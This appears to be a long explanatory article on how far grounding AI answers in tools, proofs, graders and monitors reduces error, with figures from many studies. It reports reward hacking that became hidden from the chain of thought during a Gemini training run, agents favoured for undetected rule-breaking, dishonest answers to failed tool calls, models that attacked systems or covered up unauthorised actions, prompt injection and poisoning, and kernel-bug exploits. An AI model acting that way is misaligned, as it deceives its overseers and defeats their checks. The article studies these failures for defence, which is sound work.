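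Models with extended reasoning did no better than their standard counterparts. They reported a problem 9.3 percentage points less often, changed their next action 10.4 points more often, and completed tasks about equally often. Telling two Claude models to check every result didn't help either. They caught 60.6 percent of false results without the instruction and 59.6 percent with it.

Sethi and colleagues found a simple instruction that worked very well for a different kind of failure. They tested whether a model would admit that a tool had returned nothing usable. Gemini 2.5 Flash never gave a dishonest answer when the tool reported an error. But when the tool reported success and had blacked out the value, in 45.3 percent of cases the model invented an answer, repeated the useless text as if it were an answer, or gave a false reason for refusing. The rate of dishonest answers averaged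 14.1 percent across eight kinds of failure.

The researchers then required the model to begin each answer with a line marking the retrieval as OK or FAILED, and the rate fell to 0.87 percent. When they only told the model to verify the result, the rate was between 4.5 and 6.5 percent, probably because the model still had no approved alternative to answering.

The two studies' findings are consistent because the models had to detect different kinds of error. Blacked-out text is visibly not a bank balance, so a model can recognise the failure if prompted to look. But a balance of $4,182 instead of $3,200 looks like any other balance, and an instruction to check it gives the model nothing to compare it with.

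Sethi and colleagues' test also can't measure how often the added line makes a model reject good data, because every tool in the test failed. A model that always wrote FAILED would have had a perfect score. Instead of adding the line, a developer could have ordinary software turn empty or garbled results into error messages before the model reads them. Sethi and colleagues expect this to help, but they haven't tested it.

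### Pinning, permissions and a second source

Pinning protected many of Trivy's users, and it also works for tools that run on the developer's own computer. A signature shows who released a tool. Trail of Bits' *We built the security layer MCP always needed* (2025) points out that scanning only the first installed version misses anything added in an update. The security firm recommends its own alternative, a wrapper that checks every message before it reaches the model.

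Pinning a tool's program to one version can't keep the content it fetches from changing. A developer who had pinned Context7's program would still have received the latest entries from its registry, including a malicious one. A signature also doesn't prevent a legitimate program from returning an outdated number.

Limited permissions would have contained the damage in Noma's demonstration, because an assistant that is only looking up documentation doesn't need to read files of secrets or delete anything. But as Rostamzadeh and colleagues note, a server that returns false prices is using only the access it already has, so access controls don't block them. Asking the user to approve each call has the same weakness, because the user approves the call before anyone has seen what it returns.

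If a tool returns a false value in the right format, the agent's remaining option is to check a second source. Suppose each source is wrong 2 percent of the time and their errors are independent. Both are then wrong on 0.04 percent of questions, and the agent misses the error only if they give the same wrong value. This calculation doesn't hold if both sources read from the same database, because their errors would not be independent. Checking a second source doubles the number of calls, and someone has to resolve the roughly 4 percent of questions on which the sources disagree. That extra work is worth it for the account number on a large payment but hardly for tomorrow's weather.

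### Ranking sources outside the model

When two sources disagree, the agent needs a ranking to decide which one to use. Shkolnikov argues that ordinary code outside the model must enforce this ranking, since instructing the model to follow it isn't reliable.

His system ranks the operator's instructions highest, then the user's request, then retrieved documents, and finally results from the web and tools. The rank depends on the channel through which a text arrives, whatever the text claims about itself. Anything derived from several sources takes the lowest rank among them:

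rank(a, b) = min(rank(a), rank(b))

A small program, separate from the model, allows an outside action, such as sending a payment, only if the inputs that led to it rank high enough. Shkolnikov checked all 8,729 combinations of inputs in a simplified version and found none in which a low-ranked source could trigger an action. He could extend the proof to any number of sources because adding a source can never raise the combined rank.

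The proof doesn't cover the text the model writes. To protect that text, the model first rewrites each lower-ranked source as plain statements of fact, without commands, and then answers from the labelled rewrites. In tests with the small model Gemma 4 26B, this raised the share of injections resisted from 27 to 94 percent, or 87 percent against attackers who adapted to the defence. When sources conflicted, the system followed the higher-ranked one in all 40 cases, compared with 52 percent without the defence.

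The defence required one extra call to the model for each lower-ranked channel and reduced the quality of ordinary answers by about 4 percent. The 4 percent figure is very uncertain because it reflects a difference of only one task. The model completed 23 of 30 tasks without the defence and 22 with it.

A ranking also helps only when sources conflict. If one tool is the only source for a balance, there is no other source to rank above it. An operator might reasonably rank the bank's own directory above the open web, but if someone corrupts the directory, the agent will use the false number. The proof has a similar limit for payments. It prevents a tool's result from triggering a payment, but if the customer has ordered one and the agent looks up the amount, a false amount can still go through.

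## Mathematical proofs checked by computer

A complete mathematical proof contains everything a reader needs to check it, unlike a bank balance that an agent has looked up. That reader used to be a human expert, who can miss a bad step in a long argument. Babai's algorithm for deciding whether two networks have the same structure went 14 months before Harald Helfgott found a serious error in it, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026). A proof assistant uses a small program to check the steps, so in this case trust moves to a stronger component.

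### How a proof assistant works

In Lean, the proof assistant behind the best-known AI proofs of 2026, a user writes definitions, a theorem and a proof in a formal language. This is a complete example:

```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p :=
  ⟨h.right, h.left⟩
```

The first line is the statement that, given any two propositions p and q and a proof h of "p and q", there is a proof of "q and p". A proof of "q and p" consists of a proof of q followed by a proof of p, so the second line proves the statement by taking the two halves of h in reverse order.

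Lean's kernel, the small program that accepts or rejects theorems, checks that each part of a proof proves what is required at that point. If someone swaps the halves of a proof of "p and q", the kernel finds a proof of p where a proof of q belongs and rejects the theorem. In longer proofs, other parts of Lean expand the author's shortcuts into elementary steps, and the kernel checks every step.

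The kernel checks a proof the same way whether it came from a professor, a language model or a fraudster. Even the software that expands the shortcuts is "untrusted by design", as Lean's creator writes in de Moura (2026), *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*. A model that hallucinates half its steps wastes computing time, but the kernel rejects its false proofs. The kernel also comes much closer than most grounding to meeting Anderson's conditions for a reference monitor, since it is small enough to analyze and every theorem is supposed to pass through it.

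### What the user still relies on

| Relied-on component | How it can fail | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| The formal statement and its definitions | They express something other than the intended theorem | A person who reads them |
| The axioms | An extra assumption does the work of the proof | Lean's list of the axioms each proof uses |
| The kernel | A bug lets a false proof through | A second kernel by a different author |
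| The compiler that built the kernel | The kernel runs differently from how its author wrote it | A kernel in another programming language |

In *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, Sonny tried out several of these failures with seven tiny Lean files, all of which were reported as successful builds. Five appeared to prove that 2 + 2 = 5, and one appeared to prove that 1 is prime. Checking the list of axioms exposed two of the tricks, and a fresh run of the kernel exposed one that had bypassed the kernel. Three others used misleading definitions or types and passed every kernel, so only a person reading the statement could catch them.

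Some proofs rely on the compiler more directly, through an optional shortcut in Lean that settles a statement by running compiled code instead of having the kernel check each step. Ilunga (2026), in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, exploited a bug in the code that extracts pieces of text and got Lean to display its marks of approval beside a very short, invalid proof. The bug was not in the kernel, and the list of axioms shows when a proof has used the shortcut.

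A tool called Comparator guards against several of these tricks at once. According to Reservoir, Lean's package index, the user writes the theorem in one file and lists the permitted axioms, normally three standard ones, and the prover supplies a proof in another file. The prover therefore can't quietly change the theorem. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends Comparator for any proof that might be malicious, including any AI-generated proof that nobody has reviewed.

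### A theorem that says the wrong thing

Goldbach's conjecture of 1742 is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. To state it formally, an author who isn't using a library has to define "prime", and this attempt contains a slip:

```
def IsPrime (p : ℕ) : Prop :=
  p > 1 ∧ ∀ d, 1 < d → d < p → ¬ (p ∣ d)

theorem goldbach : ∀ n, n > 2 → Even n →
    ∃ p q, IsPrime p ∧ IsPrime q ∧ p + q = n
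```

The definition should require that no number d between 1 and p divides p, which is written ¬ (d ∣ p) in Lean. The author has swapped the letters, so the definition requires that p divides no smaller number d. This is always true, because no number divides a smaller positive one. Every number above 1 therefore counts as prime, including 4 and 98.

The theorem has become trivial. For any even n above 2, p = 2 and q = n − 2 satisfy it; for example, 100 = 2 + 98. The statement is true but isn't Goldbach's conjecture, so it can be proved in a few lines of Lean that every correct kernel will accept. A reader might spot the swapped letters, or might find that she can't prove 4 isn't prime.

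A slip that makes a theorem false does less damage, because nobody can then prove the theorem. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem whose author has forgotten that Lean's natural numbers include 0. The statement is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

A successful proof is some evidence that the definitions in its statement are right. The company Axiom has produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the building blocks of finite symmetry. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library, and Buzzard hasn't met anyone who claims to have checked the most intricate ones carefully. He thinks the best evidence that they are right is that the proof went through. If a definition described one of the groups wrongly,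 the real group would probably be missing from the list, and the theorem would be false. But a successful proof doesn't rule out a mistake that makes the theorem easier to prove, such as too narrow a definition of "simple".

Sometimes the theorem stated in the code is not the one the paper claims. OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, about 45 percent of them with Lean code. According to Buzzard's Xena post, for about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code doesn't state the paper's main result. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed otherwise. Still, a reader who sees that a paper comes with Lean code but doesn't check what the code states, like one who sees a link but doesn't open it, doesn't know whether it supports the claim.

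OpenAI has retracted three of the papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. That is what one would expect if machine checking works, but three papers are too few to prove much.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that we may learn nothing about a written proof from an AI system's formal translation of it, because the system can change the argument until Lean accepts it. Their main example is OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluids can blow up. They show that the formal and written arguments don't correspond. This is a serious problem for someone who wants to learn from the written proof. It matters less for the truth of the theorem, which the formal proof establishes as long as the theorem is stated correctly in Lean.

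Bastounis and colleagues also show that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve. But that result covers all possible texts, so it doesn't prevent an expert from reading one short statement correctly.

### The proofs of autumn 2026

The Exponential Time Hypothesis is about 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n on-off switches can be set to meet every condition in a list, where each condition involves three of the switches. Trying all the settings takes 2^n attempts. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that no algorithm can do fundamentally better: for some constant c above zero, every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps. Hundreds of papers built on this assumption.

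On October 26, 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both published AI-written refutations with Lean proofs. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post by the theorist Lance Fortnow, gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm. Apart from a polynomial factor, it is

2^O(n log log n / √log n)

The exponent eventually falls below cn for every c above zero, so the hypothesis is false. OpenAI's Lean proof covers a slightly slower running time, with (log log n)² in place of log log n. This exponent also eventually falls below cn, so the proof still refutes the hypothesis, but it doesn't establish the paper's exact bound.

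The kernel had checked the steps, but people still had to confirm that the formal statements described the right problem. Popular AI (2026), in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*, says they had to check whether the formulas in the Lean file are ordinary 3-SAT formulas, and whether its definitions of a machine and of running time match the ones computer scientists use. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, read OpenAI's statement and judged it a correct version of the intended result, with the weaker bound. Anthropic kept its statement file short so that a reader could check it, and had AI models compare the Lean proof with the printed one. A volunteer, Totó Busnello, read both companies' statements by hand.

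Another volunteer, Carlos Toledo, noticed that both Lean proofs measured time on a theoretical machine, while the papers gave times for a model of an ordinary computer. The step between the two was informal. Novaknown reports that he closed this gap on November 6 with further checks, though some of the connecting steps are in prose. An error in the informal step was unlikely, because an ordinary computer can simulate such a machine with little loss of speed.

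The proofs people wrote afterwards made these questions less important. Within two days, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted simpler versions that gave up the best bounds for clarity. A month later, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass published an elementary, self-contained, 18-page refutation, described in *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026). Mazor and Pass used ChatGPT extensively but credit the main ideas to themselves. A mathematician can follow such a proof from start to finish without relying on Lean or either company's definitions.

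A correct statement can still mislead someone who reads too much into it. Szeider calculated that the version of OpenAI's algorithm with the best bound does no more than exhaustive search on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. No computer could store a larger input, so the algorithm won't solve any practical problem faster, even though the hypothesis is false.

In November the method faced a harder test with the Riemann hypothesis, a question about how the prime numbers are distributed. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof made with Claude as about 17 million lines of Lean code. There was no readable paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, but Lean's users confirmed the next day that the code proves the hypothesis.

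They could do so because the statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, whose definitions human experts check carefully. Nobody had to trust the prover's account of what he had proved. Alpöge had announced a more general theorem, but the confirmation covers only Mathlib's statement. On the same day, a human author's 940-page draft proof, written in ordinary prose, appeared, and within hours readers using AI models were reporting problems in it.

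Anyone can repeat a Lean check in principle, but the largest checks need unusually powerful computers. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, and he needed a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Most people therefore rely on the few who have run the check.

### Bugs in the kernel

On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about repeatedly halving a number if it is even, or tripling it and adding 1 if it is odd. He had produced the disproof with AI assistance, and Lean accepted it, but it was invalid because it exploited a bug in Lean's kernel. De Moura explains that Lean's users can define new types of object, and when one type is nested inside another, the kernel builds a helper type. The helper type omitted some parameters,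 so the kernel never checked them, and they could contain an invalid expression. This bug meant the kernel could accept a proof of any statement, including a false one.

Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the false proof to a few lines and reported the bug. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour later.

The false proof had also passed nanoda, a separate kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in another language, Rust. Nanoda didn't have the official kernel's bug, but Kumar had used a week-old version with an unrelated bug, and the proof exploited both. The current version would have rejected it. A third checker, lean4lean, wasn't an independent check here because its author had copied the design of the faulty part of the official kernel, including the bug. *Lean4Lean* (2024) explains that the checker was written in Lean itself so that it could eventually be proved correct, but that proof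 hadn't yet covered the faulty part.

Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, doubts that second kernels are worth the trouble. He helped create Isabelle, another proof assistant, and notes that it has had soundness bugs too. As of July 30, he knew of no case where an independent checker had caught an error that a kernel missed. He compared using a second kernel to towing a spare car that also breaks down.

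Two days later, de Moura reported that Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used a cybersecurity AI to find more bugs in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught every one. This is only a partial answer, because the tests were deliberate and Paulson could reply that no second kernel has yet stopped a false theorem in normal use. But such tests should matter a lot to a user who worries about deliberate attacks.

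AI has made these bugs much easier to find. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), Breitner recalls that people found very few in the years before 2026, then a short burst. Patrick Hulin found one in July with GPT-5.6 Sol (Lean Language Reference, *Lean 4.32.1*, 2026), and the September release fixed three more found through AI testing (Lean Language Reference, *Lean 4.34.0*, 2026). Some users worry that a model told to prove a theorem might look for a kernel bug as an easier route. Breitner hasn't seen any model try this without being asked.

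His own response was to build a kernel called con-leche and have Claude prove that it never accepts a proof of a false statement. He finished it shortly before the Riemann proof appeared, and Lean's users ran it on that proof. The kernel still relies on the compiler that turns it into a working program, so he also had AI translate it into Rust, on the assumption that two different compilers are very unlikely to share a bug. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) explains that a single command now rechecks a project with the official kernel and four others. Trust in con-leche is partly circular, because the official kernel checked its correctness proof. That proof also assumes that ordinary set theory is free of contradictions, as does nearly all of modern mathematics.

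### Questions without a formal statement

A developer could write in Lean that a bank's fraud line has a certain phone number. But the number doesn't follow from any definition, so somebody would have to enter it as an assumption. Lean's kernel would confirm only that the answer follows from that assumption, and the customer would be relying on whoever entered it to have the right number.

Other questions are hard to state precisely. Nobody has a complete formal definition of a safe dose for a particular patient, or of when a court opinion supports a lawyer's argument. Parts of such questions can be stated exactly. Once a lawyer knows that she has 60 days to appeal, software can calculate the deadline without error. But that calculation would not have caught the earlier mistake of applying the 30-day rule.

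Outside mathematics, proof checking is most promising for computer programs, because a developer can often specify what a program should do. But the specification can be wrong. If it requires a sorting program to return a list in order but doesn't require the list to contain the original items, a program that always returns an empty list meets it. When nobody can specify a correct answer this precisely, developers often use a second AI model to judge the answers.

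## AI models that grade or monitor other models

Model graders produced many of the published figures on grounding. For example, GPT-5.4-mini graded every answer in SearchGEO, and HallOumi classified medical statements in Google's AI Overviews as supported or unsupported. Developers also use graders in training, where the score determines which answers the model learns to repeat. Monitors, by contrast, watch a model while it works.

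Before model graders, developers relied on answer keys and on experts who read the answers. They now rely on the grader, which can score millions of answers, and on whatever tests they have run on it. Before monitors, users relied on the model's training and on somebody noticing when the model went wrong. A monitor that only raises flags leaves both of those safeguards in place. But an operator who supervises an agent less because a monitor is running is relying on the monitor.

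### How well graders agree with experts

Researchers usually test a grader by having people score a sample of the same answers. Many report Cohen's kappa, which removes the agreement that luck would produce:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_o is the observed share of agreement and P_e is the share expected by chance. If two readers each pass half of the answers, they would agree half the time by chance, so P_e is 0.5. If they actually agree on 90 percent, κ is 0.8.

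People also disagree with each other, so their agreement with one another is the natural baseline for a model's agreement with them. Five studies report both figures. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) covers the accuracy of answers, and *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) covers a test of scientific discovery. *InsightPro* (2026) covers research ideas, *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) covers pairs of AI-written research reports, and *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (2025) covers simulated legal mediation.

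| Study | Measure | Grader and people | People with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Judge's Verdict* | κ, best graders | 0.78–0.82 | 0.80 |
| *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws?* | κ, validity score | 0.82 | 0.82–0.91 |
| *InsightPro* | Correlation, six criteria | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| *The Alien Space of Science* | Same preference | 68% | 58% |
| *Simulating Dispute Mediation* | κ, satisfaction score | 0.23–0.36 | 0.34 |

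The best graders match people about as well as people match each other. They can even do slightly better, as in the third and fourth rows, because a grader close to the experts' average disagrees with each expert only over that expert's own quirks, while two experts differ over the quirks of both. (The 68 percent comes from only ten pairs of reports, and its confidence interval runs from 54 to 80 percent.)

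Matching experts is a low standard when they barely agree with each other. In *InsightPro*, GPT-6 Astra agreed with the experts as well as they agreed with each other on every criterion except soundness, which the experts also agreed on least. Soundness is probably where a developer most needs a reliable check. A weaker grader, Qwen3.8-27B, reached an average correlation of only 0.43.

Results in legal work are mixed. *AppellateGen* (2026) compared an AI grader with four legal experts on 50 cases and found a kappa of 0.452 on one categorical judgment. The paper calls this "substantial", but it would be moderate on the usual scale. On four other scores, the correlations ranged from 0.453 to 0.770.

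### Two graders with the same accuracy

A grader's overall accuracy doesn't reveal which answers it misjudges. Suppose a bank's chatbot answers 1,000 questions and gets 100 wrong. Two graders each judge 90 percent of the answers correctly, but the second learned from the same old web pages as the chatbot and shares many of its misconceptions:

| | Unrelated errors | Shared misconceptions |
|---|---|---|
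| Wrong answers caught | 90 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| Right answers rejected | 90 of 900 | 40 of 900 |
| Correct verdicts in total | 900 | 900 |

A test that reported only accuracy would rate the two graders equally, even though the second misses six times as many wrong answers.

Different AI models share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, whereas random choice would give 33 percent. This agreement was more common between models from the same company, and between more accurate models even when they came from different companies.

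Random choice is a low baseline for this overlap, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Mistakes in the answer key may also add to the overlap, because every model that gives the true answer is then marked wrong for the same response. That would affect the most accurate models most. The overlap still affects grading. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for marking others, this inflated the scores of less accurate models, especially those from the same company. It also lowered the scores of more accurate models, because their right answers were marked wrong wherever the grading model had made a mistake.

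### Panels of judges

Developers sometimes have several models vote, hoping their errors will cancel out. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models had to decide whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and the right answer was the majority view of 100 people.

The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent votes that would carry the same information, where k is the number of judges and φ the average correlation:

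k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

Adding more judges of the same kind could not raise this above 1/φ, or about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, when independent errors would have produced less than one such item. Unanimous verdicts were right 90.9 percent of the time.

The panel scored 72.0 percent and its best member 71.8 percent. On two other sets of questions, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. A panel may still suit a developer who doesn't know which judge is best. Kohli deliberately included many items that people disagree about, so some of the "errors" may be defensible readings. The judges are older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

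Models also make similar errors in other fields. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 percent, below the best single model's 90.5 percent. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. The comparison is rough because the human figure comes from earlier research. Also, an event that surprises everybody makes any group's errors correlate.

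Choosing a checker from another company may do little to stop it from accepting the same false claims as the model it checks. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had 15 open-weight models judge the same claims and counted how often two of them accepted the same false one. They read the models' verdicts partly with probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation of their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another type, that share rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent. Shared acceptance depends on each model's error rate as well as on the correlation, and it varied far more between individual pairs, from 0.5 to 29 percent. Developers would therefore do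 better to test specific pairs than to choose a checker by company.

Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors without an answer key. They gave each model a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. If two models both accept both claims, they must share an error. In the worst case, 37 percent of the claims that two models jointly accepted were false, and this method could prove that at least 11 percent were false. But it can't detect a shared error when both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because their answers are consistent.

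Memory shared by a grader and the model it grades matters less when the grader gets its evidence elsewhere. A grader that opens a bank's current contact page can reject an old phone number that it would have accepted from memory, but anyone who can alter that page could then mislead the grader.

### How training turns a grader's errors into targets

A grader that only measures a finished model leaves that model's errors as they were. A grader used in training changes them, through a loop of four steps:

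1. The model writes several answers to a question.
2. The grader scores each answer.
3. Training software adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely.
4. The loop repeats with new questions, many thousands of times.

The loop never compares an answer with the truth, so if the grader passes a wrong answer, training reinforces it as it would a correct one.

Suppose a grader passes every right answer and 10 percent of wrong ones, and a model is trained until it gives only answers that pass, in the same relative proportions as before. On an easy question that the model got right 70 percent of the time before training, 70 right answers and 3 wrong ones pass out of every 100, so the trained model is right 96 percent of the time. On a hard question that it got right 2 percent of the time before training, 2 right answers and an average of 9.8 wrong ones pass, so the trained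 model is right only 17 percent of the time.

Accuracy has risen on both questions, which is why developers train this way. But the grader, which used to catch 90 percent of the wrong answers, now catches none, so anyone who uses it to evaluate the trained model will measure perfect accuracy. Real training won't preserve the proportions, and may favour whichever passing answers are easiest to learn.

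Developers test graders before training with them. In *Multi-Source Retrieval and Reasoning for Legal Sentencing Prediction* (2026), researchers compared three candidate graders with three legal experts on 200 cases. They chose Qwen3-32B, which agreed most closely with the experts, to grade the smaller Qwen3-8B. GPT-4o agreed less, possibly because it had seen less Chinese legal text. The choice is sensible, but the two Qwen models are from the same family, and the grader's agreement with experts on a sample of answers may not last once training has changed the answers.

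*Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) applies similar reasoning to agents that are rewarded for finishing a task and penalised when an imperfect monitor detects a violation. Suppose an agent finishes 60 percent of its tasks when it follows the rules and 95 percent when it breaks them, the monitor detects 20 percent of violations, and the penalty equals the reward for one finished task. Breaking the rules then earns an average of 0.95 − 0.20 = 0.75 per task, against 0.60 for following them, so training favours breaking them. A better monitor could reverse the result, but Baum argues that further training can also make the agent better at avoiding detection. The argument is about incentives and doesn't establish how often this happens in practice.

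### The Gemini 4 Argon training run

Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives an example with figures. In one run, a penalty for reward hacking accidentally applied to the model's chain of thought, the text it produces while working towards its answer. Reward hacking means earning the reward without doing the task as intended.

The penalty could now apply when a model discussed a shortcut. The model could avoid it either by not taking shortcuts or by not mentioning them, and training rewarded both. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), terms related to hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training, while signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26 percent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent at the start of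 training to 36.4 percent by the end.

If shortcuts increased by 26 percent, as the signs of them did, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number not mentioned in the reasoning grew from 11 to 46. Someone who tracked only the mentions would have concluded that shortcuts were becoming less common.

A comparable run supports the view that the penalty caused the drop in mentions of hacking. When Google calculated the penalty without using the reasoning, these mentions stayed roughly constant throughout training. This was a small run that wasn't part of any production model, so the percentages may not carry over to other models. The figures also don't imply that the model intended to hide anything, because training can make words rarer without the model planning it.

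Even at the end, the reasoning mentioned 63.6 percent of the shortcuts, so it was still worth reading. But the reasoning is good evidence only as long as nothing in training rewards a model for how its reasoning looks. A developer who penalises suspicious thoughts may see fewer of them and no longer be able to tell whether the behaviour has changed. This is why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

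Reasoning may become less informative even without the penalty. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, an account of work at Anthropic, Lindsey (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Some models can also control what they write in their reasoning. In *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, Cheng (2026) notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro is better at this than any current model, and that the benchmark for measuring this ability didn't exist when Google released the model.

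### What monitors catch

If a model's text leaves things out, a monitor can read its internal activity instead. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes an automated pipeline that looked for unusually strong activity in certain internal patterns during training. The pipeline flagged episodes in which the model manipulated people, bypassed security or broke rules. In one episode, a pattern that researchers had labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active when the model proposed emptying files it couldn't delete. The label describes where the pattern tends to appear and doesn't establish that the model feels guilt.

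*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes another tool, which translates a model's internal activity into sentences. It uses two models trained together. The first turns a list of numbers from inside the model being studied into a description, and the second tries to rebuild the numbers from the description alone. Leaving out important information makes the rebuilding worse, so training pushes the first model to include it. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases that a monitor reading only the model's text would have missed, in which the model took its situation to be a test but did not write this down.

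The descriptions can still be wrong. Training rewards accurate rebuilding, which doesn't guarantee that a human will understand the text correctly, and both parts of the tool start as copies of the model they read. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore confirmed their findings with other methods. This is practical for an investigation that takes days, but harder for a monitor that has to decide within seconds whether to block an action.

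Anthropic now uses tools of this kind as a basis for monitors in production. Lindsey explains that the need is growing because Claude and other systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Developers need to catch such behaviour as it happens and work out its causes afterwards. His team considers the tools useful for this but not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The published cases are better evidence of the tools' usefulness than of their reliability, because they come from training and testing before release and don't include a rate of missed violations in everyday use.

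A monitor can be valuable without being reliable enough to act without human review. Suppose 100 of a million agent sessions involve a serious violation, and a monitor catches 90 of them but also flags 1 percent of the harmless sessions. Reviewers would read about 10,000 flagged sessions instead of a million and find 90 violations they would otherwise almost certainly have missed. If the monitor blocked sessions automatically, it would stop more than a hundred legitimate ones for every real violation. It would miss the other ten violations either way, which may be tolerable if the agent can only edit drafts, but not if it can move customers' money.

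## Comparing the cases to see when total risk falls

Grounding lowers total risk when the errors it removes outweigh the ones it introduces. Simple algebra helps estimate when that happens and separates what researchers have measured from what they haven't.

### The break-even share of attacked questions

Four numbers are enough for a first estimate:

- e₀ is the share of questions that a model answers wrongly without grounding.
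- e₁ is the share it answers wrongly with grounding when nobody attacks.
- a is the share of questions on which an attacker's material reaches the model.
- s is the attack success rate on those questions.

When an attack succeeds, the answer is wrong. When it fails, the model still makes ordinary errors at the rate e₁. The error rate on an attacked question is therefore s + (1 − s)e₁, which equals e₁ + s(1 − e₁). Over all questions,

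grounded error rate = e₁ + a·s·(1 − e₁)

If nobody attacks the ungrounded model, grounding breaks even when this equals e₀, which happens at

a* = (e₀ − e₁) / (s·(1 − e₁))

In an invented example, a chatbot has e₀ = 0.20, e₁ = 0.08 and s = 0.30. The break-even share is 0.12 / 0.276, so attackers would have to reach about 43 percent of all questions to cancel the benefit. But on the questions they reach, grounding raises the error rate from 20 to about 36 percent. Grounding could therefore help nearly all of a bank's customers while almost doubling the risk for the few a fraudster targets.

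Grounding helps even on attacked questions if s is below (e₀ − e₁) / (1 − e₁), which is 13 percent here. Seven of the 13 models that Chen and colleagues tested in SearchGEO had an s below that threshold.

The break-even share depends heavily on how often the model was wrong to begin with. The table's first and last rows use measured hallucination rates, without and with web search, for Claude Opus 4.5 on hard questions and GPT-5 on easier ones. The attack success rates come from other tests, so the combinations are only a rough guide to scale. The 13.4 percent rate is SearchGEO's average, and the 97 percent rate is PoisonedRAG's result for GPT-4 on Natural Questions.

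| Error rate without and with grounding | Break-even if s = 13.4% | If s = 30% | If s = 97% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 30% | Never reached | Never reached | 44% |
| 20% and 8% (invented) | 97% | 43% | 13% |
| 1.1% and 0.7% | 3.0% | 1.3% | 0.4% |

Search removes so many errors on hard questions that most attacks can't cancel the gain, but a few attacks can cancel it on questions that the model nearly always gets right from memory.

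Published attack success rates can overstate s. On HotpotQA, Dahal and Xiong found the attacker's answer in 17 of 100 responses before planting anything and in 60 after planting one text per question. Using 0.60 for s in the formula would count some of those 17 twice. An s of about 0.52 takes the rate from 17 to 60 percent.

Attackers may also target the ungrounded model, by poisoning its training data. If they succeed on a share s₀ of the same questions, its error rate becomes e₀ + a·s₀·(1 − e₀), and the break-even share becomes

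a* = (e₀ − e₁) / (s·(1 − e₁) − s₀·(1 − e₀))

In the example, setting s₀ to 0.05 raises it from 43 to 51 percent. If s₀ is above about 0.2, grounding is better no matter how many questions attackers reach. Nobody has measured s₀ for a chosen false answer to an ordinary question, and it may be close to zero. Poisoned training data could also raise s.

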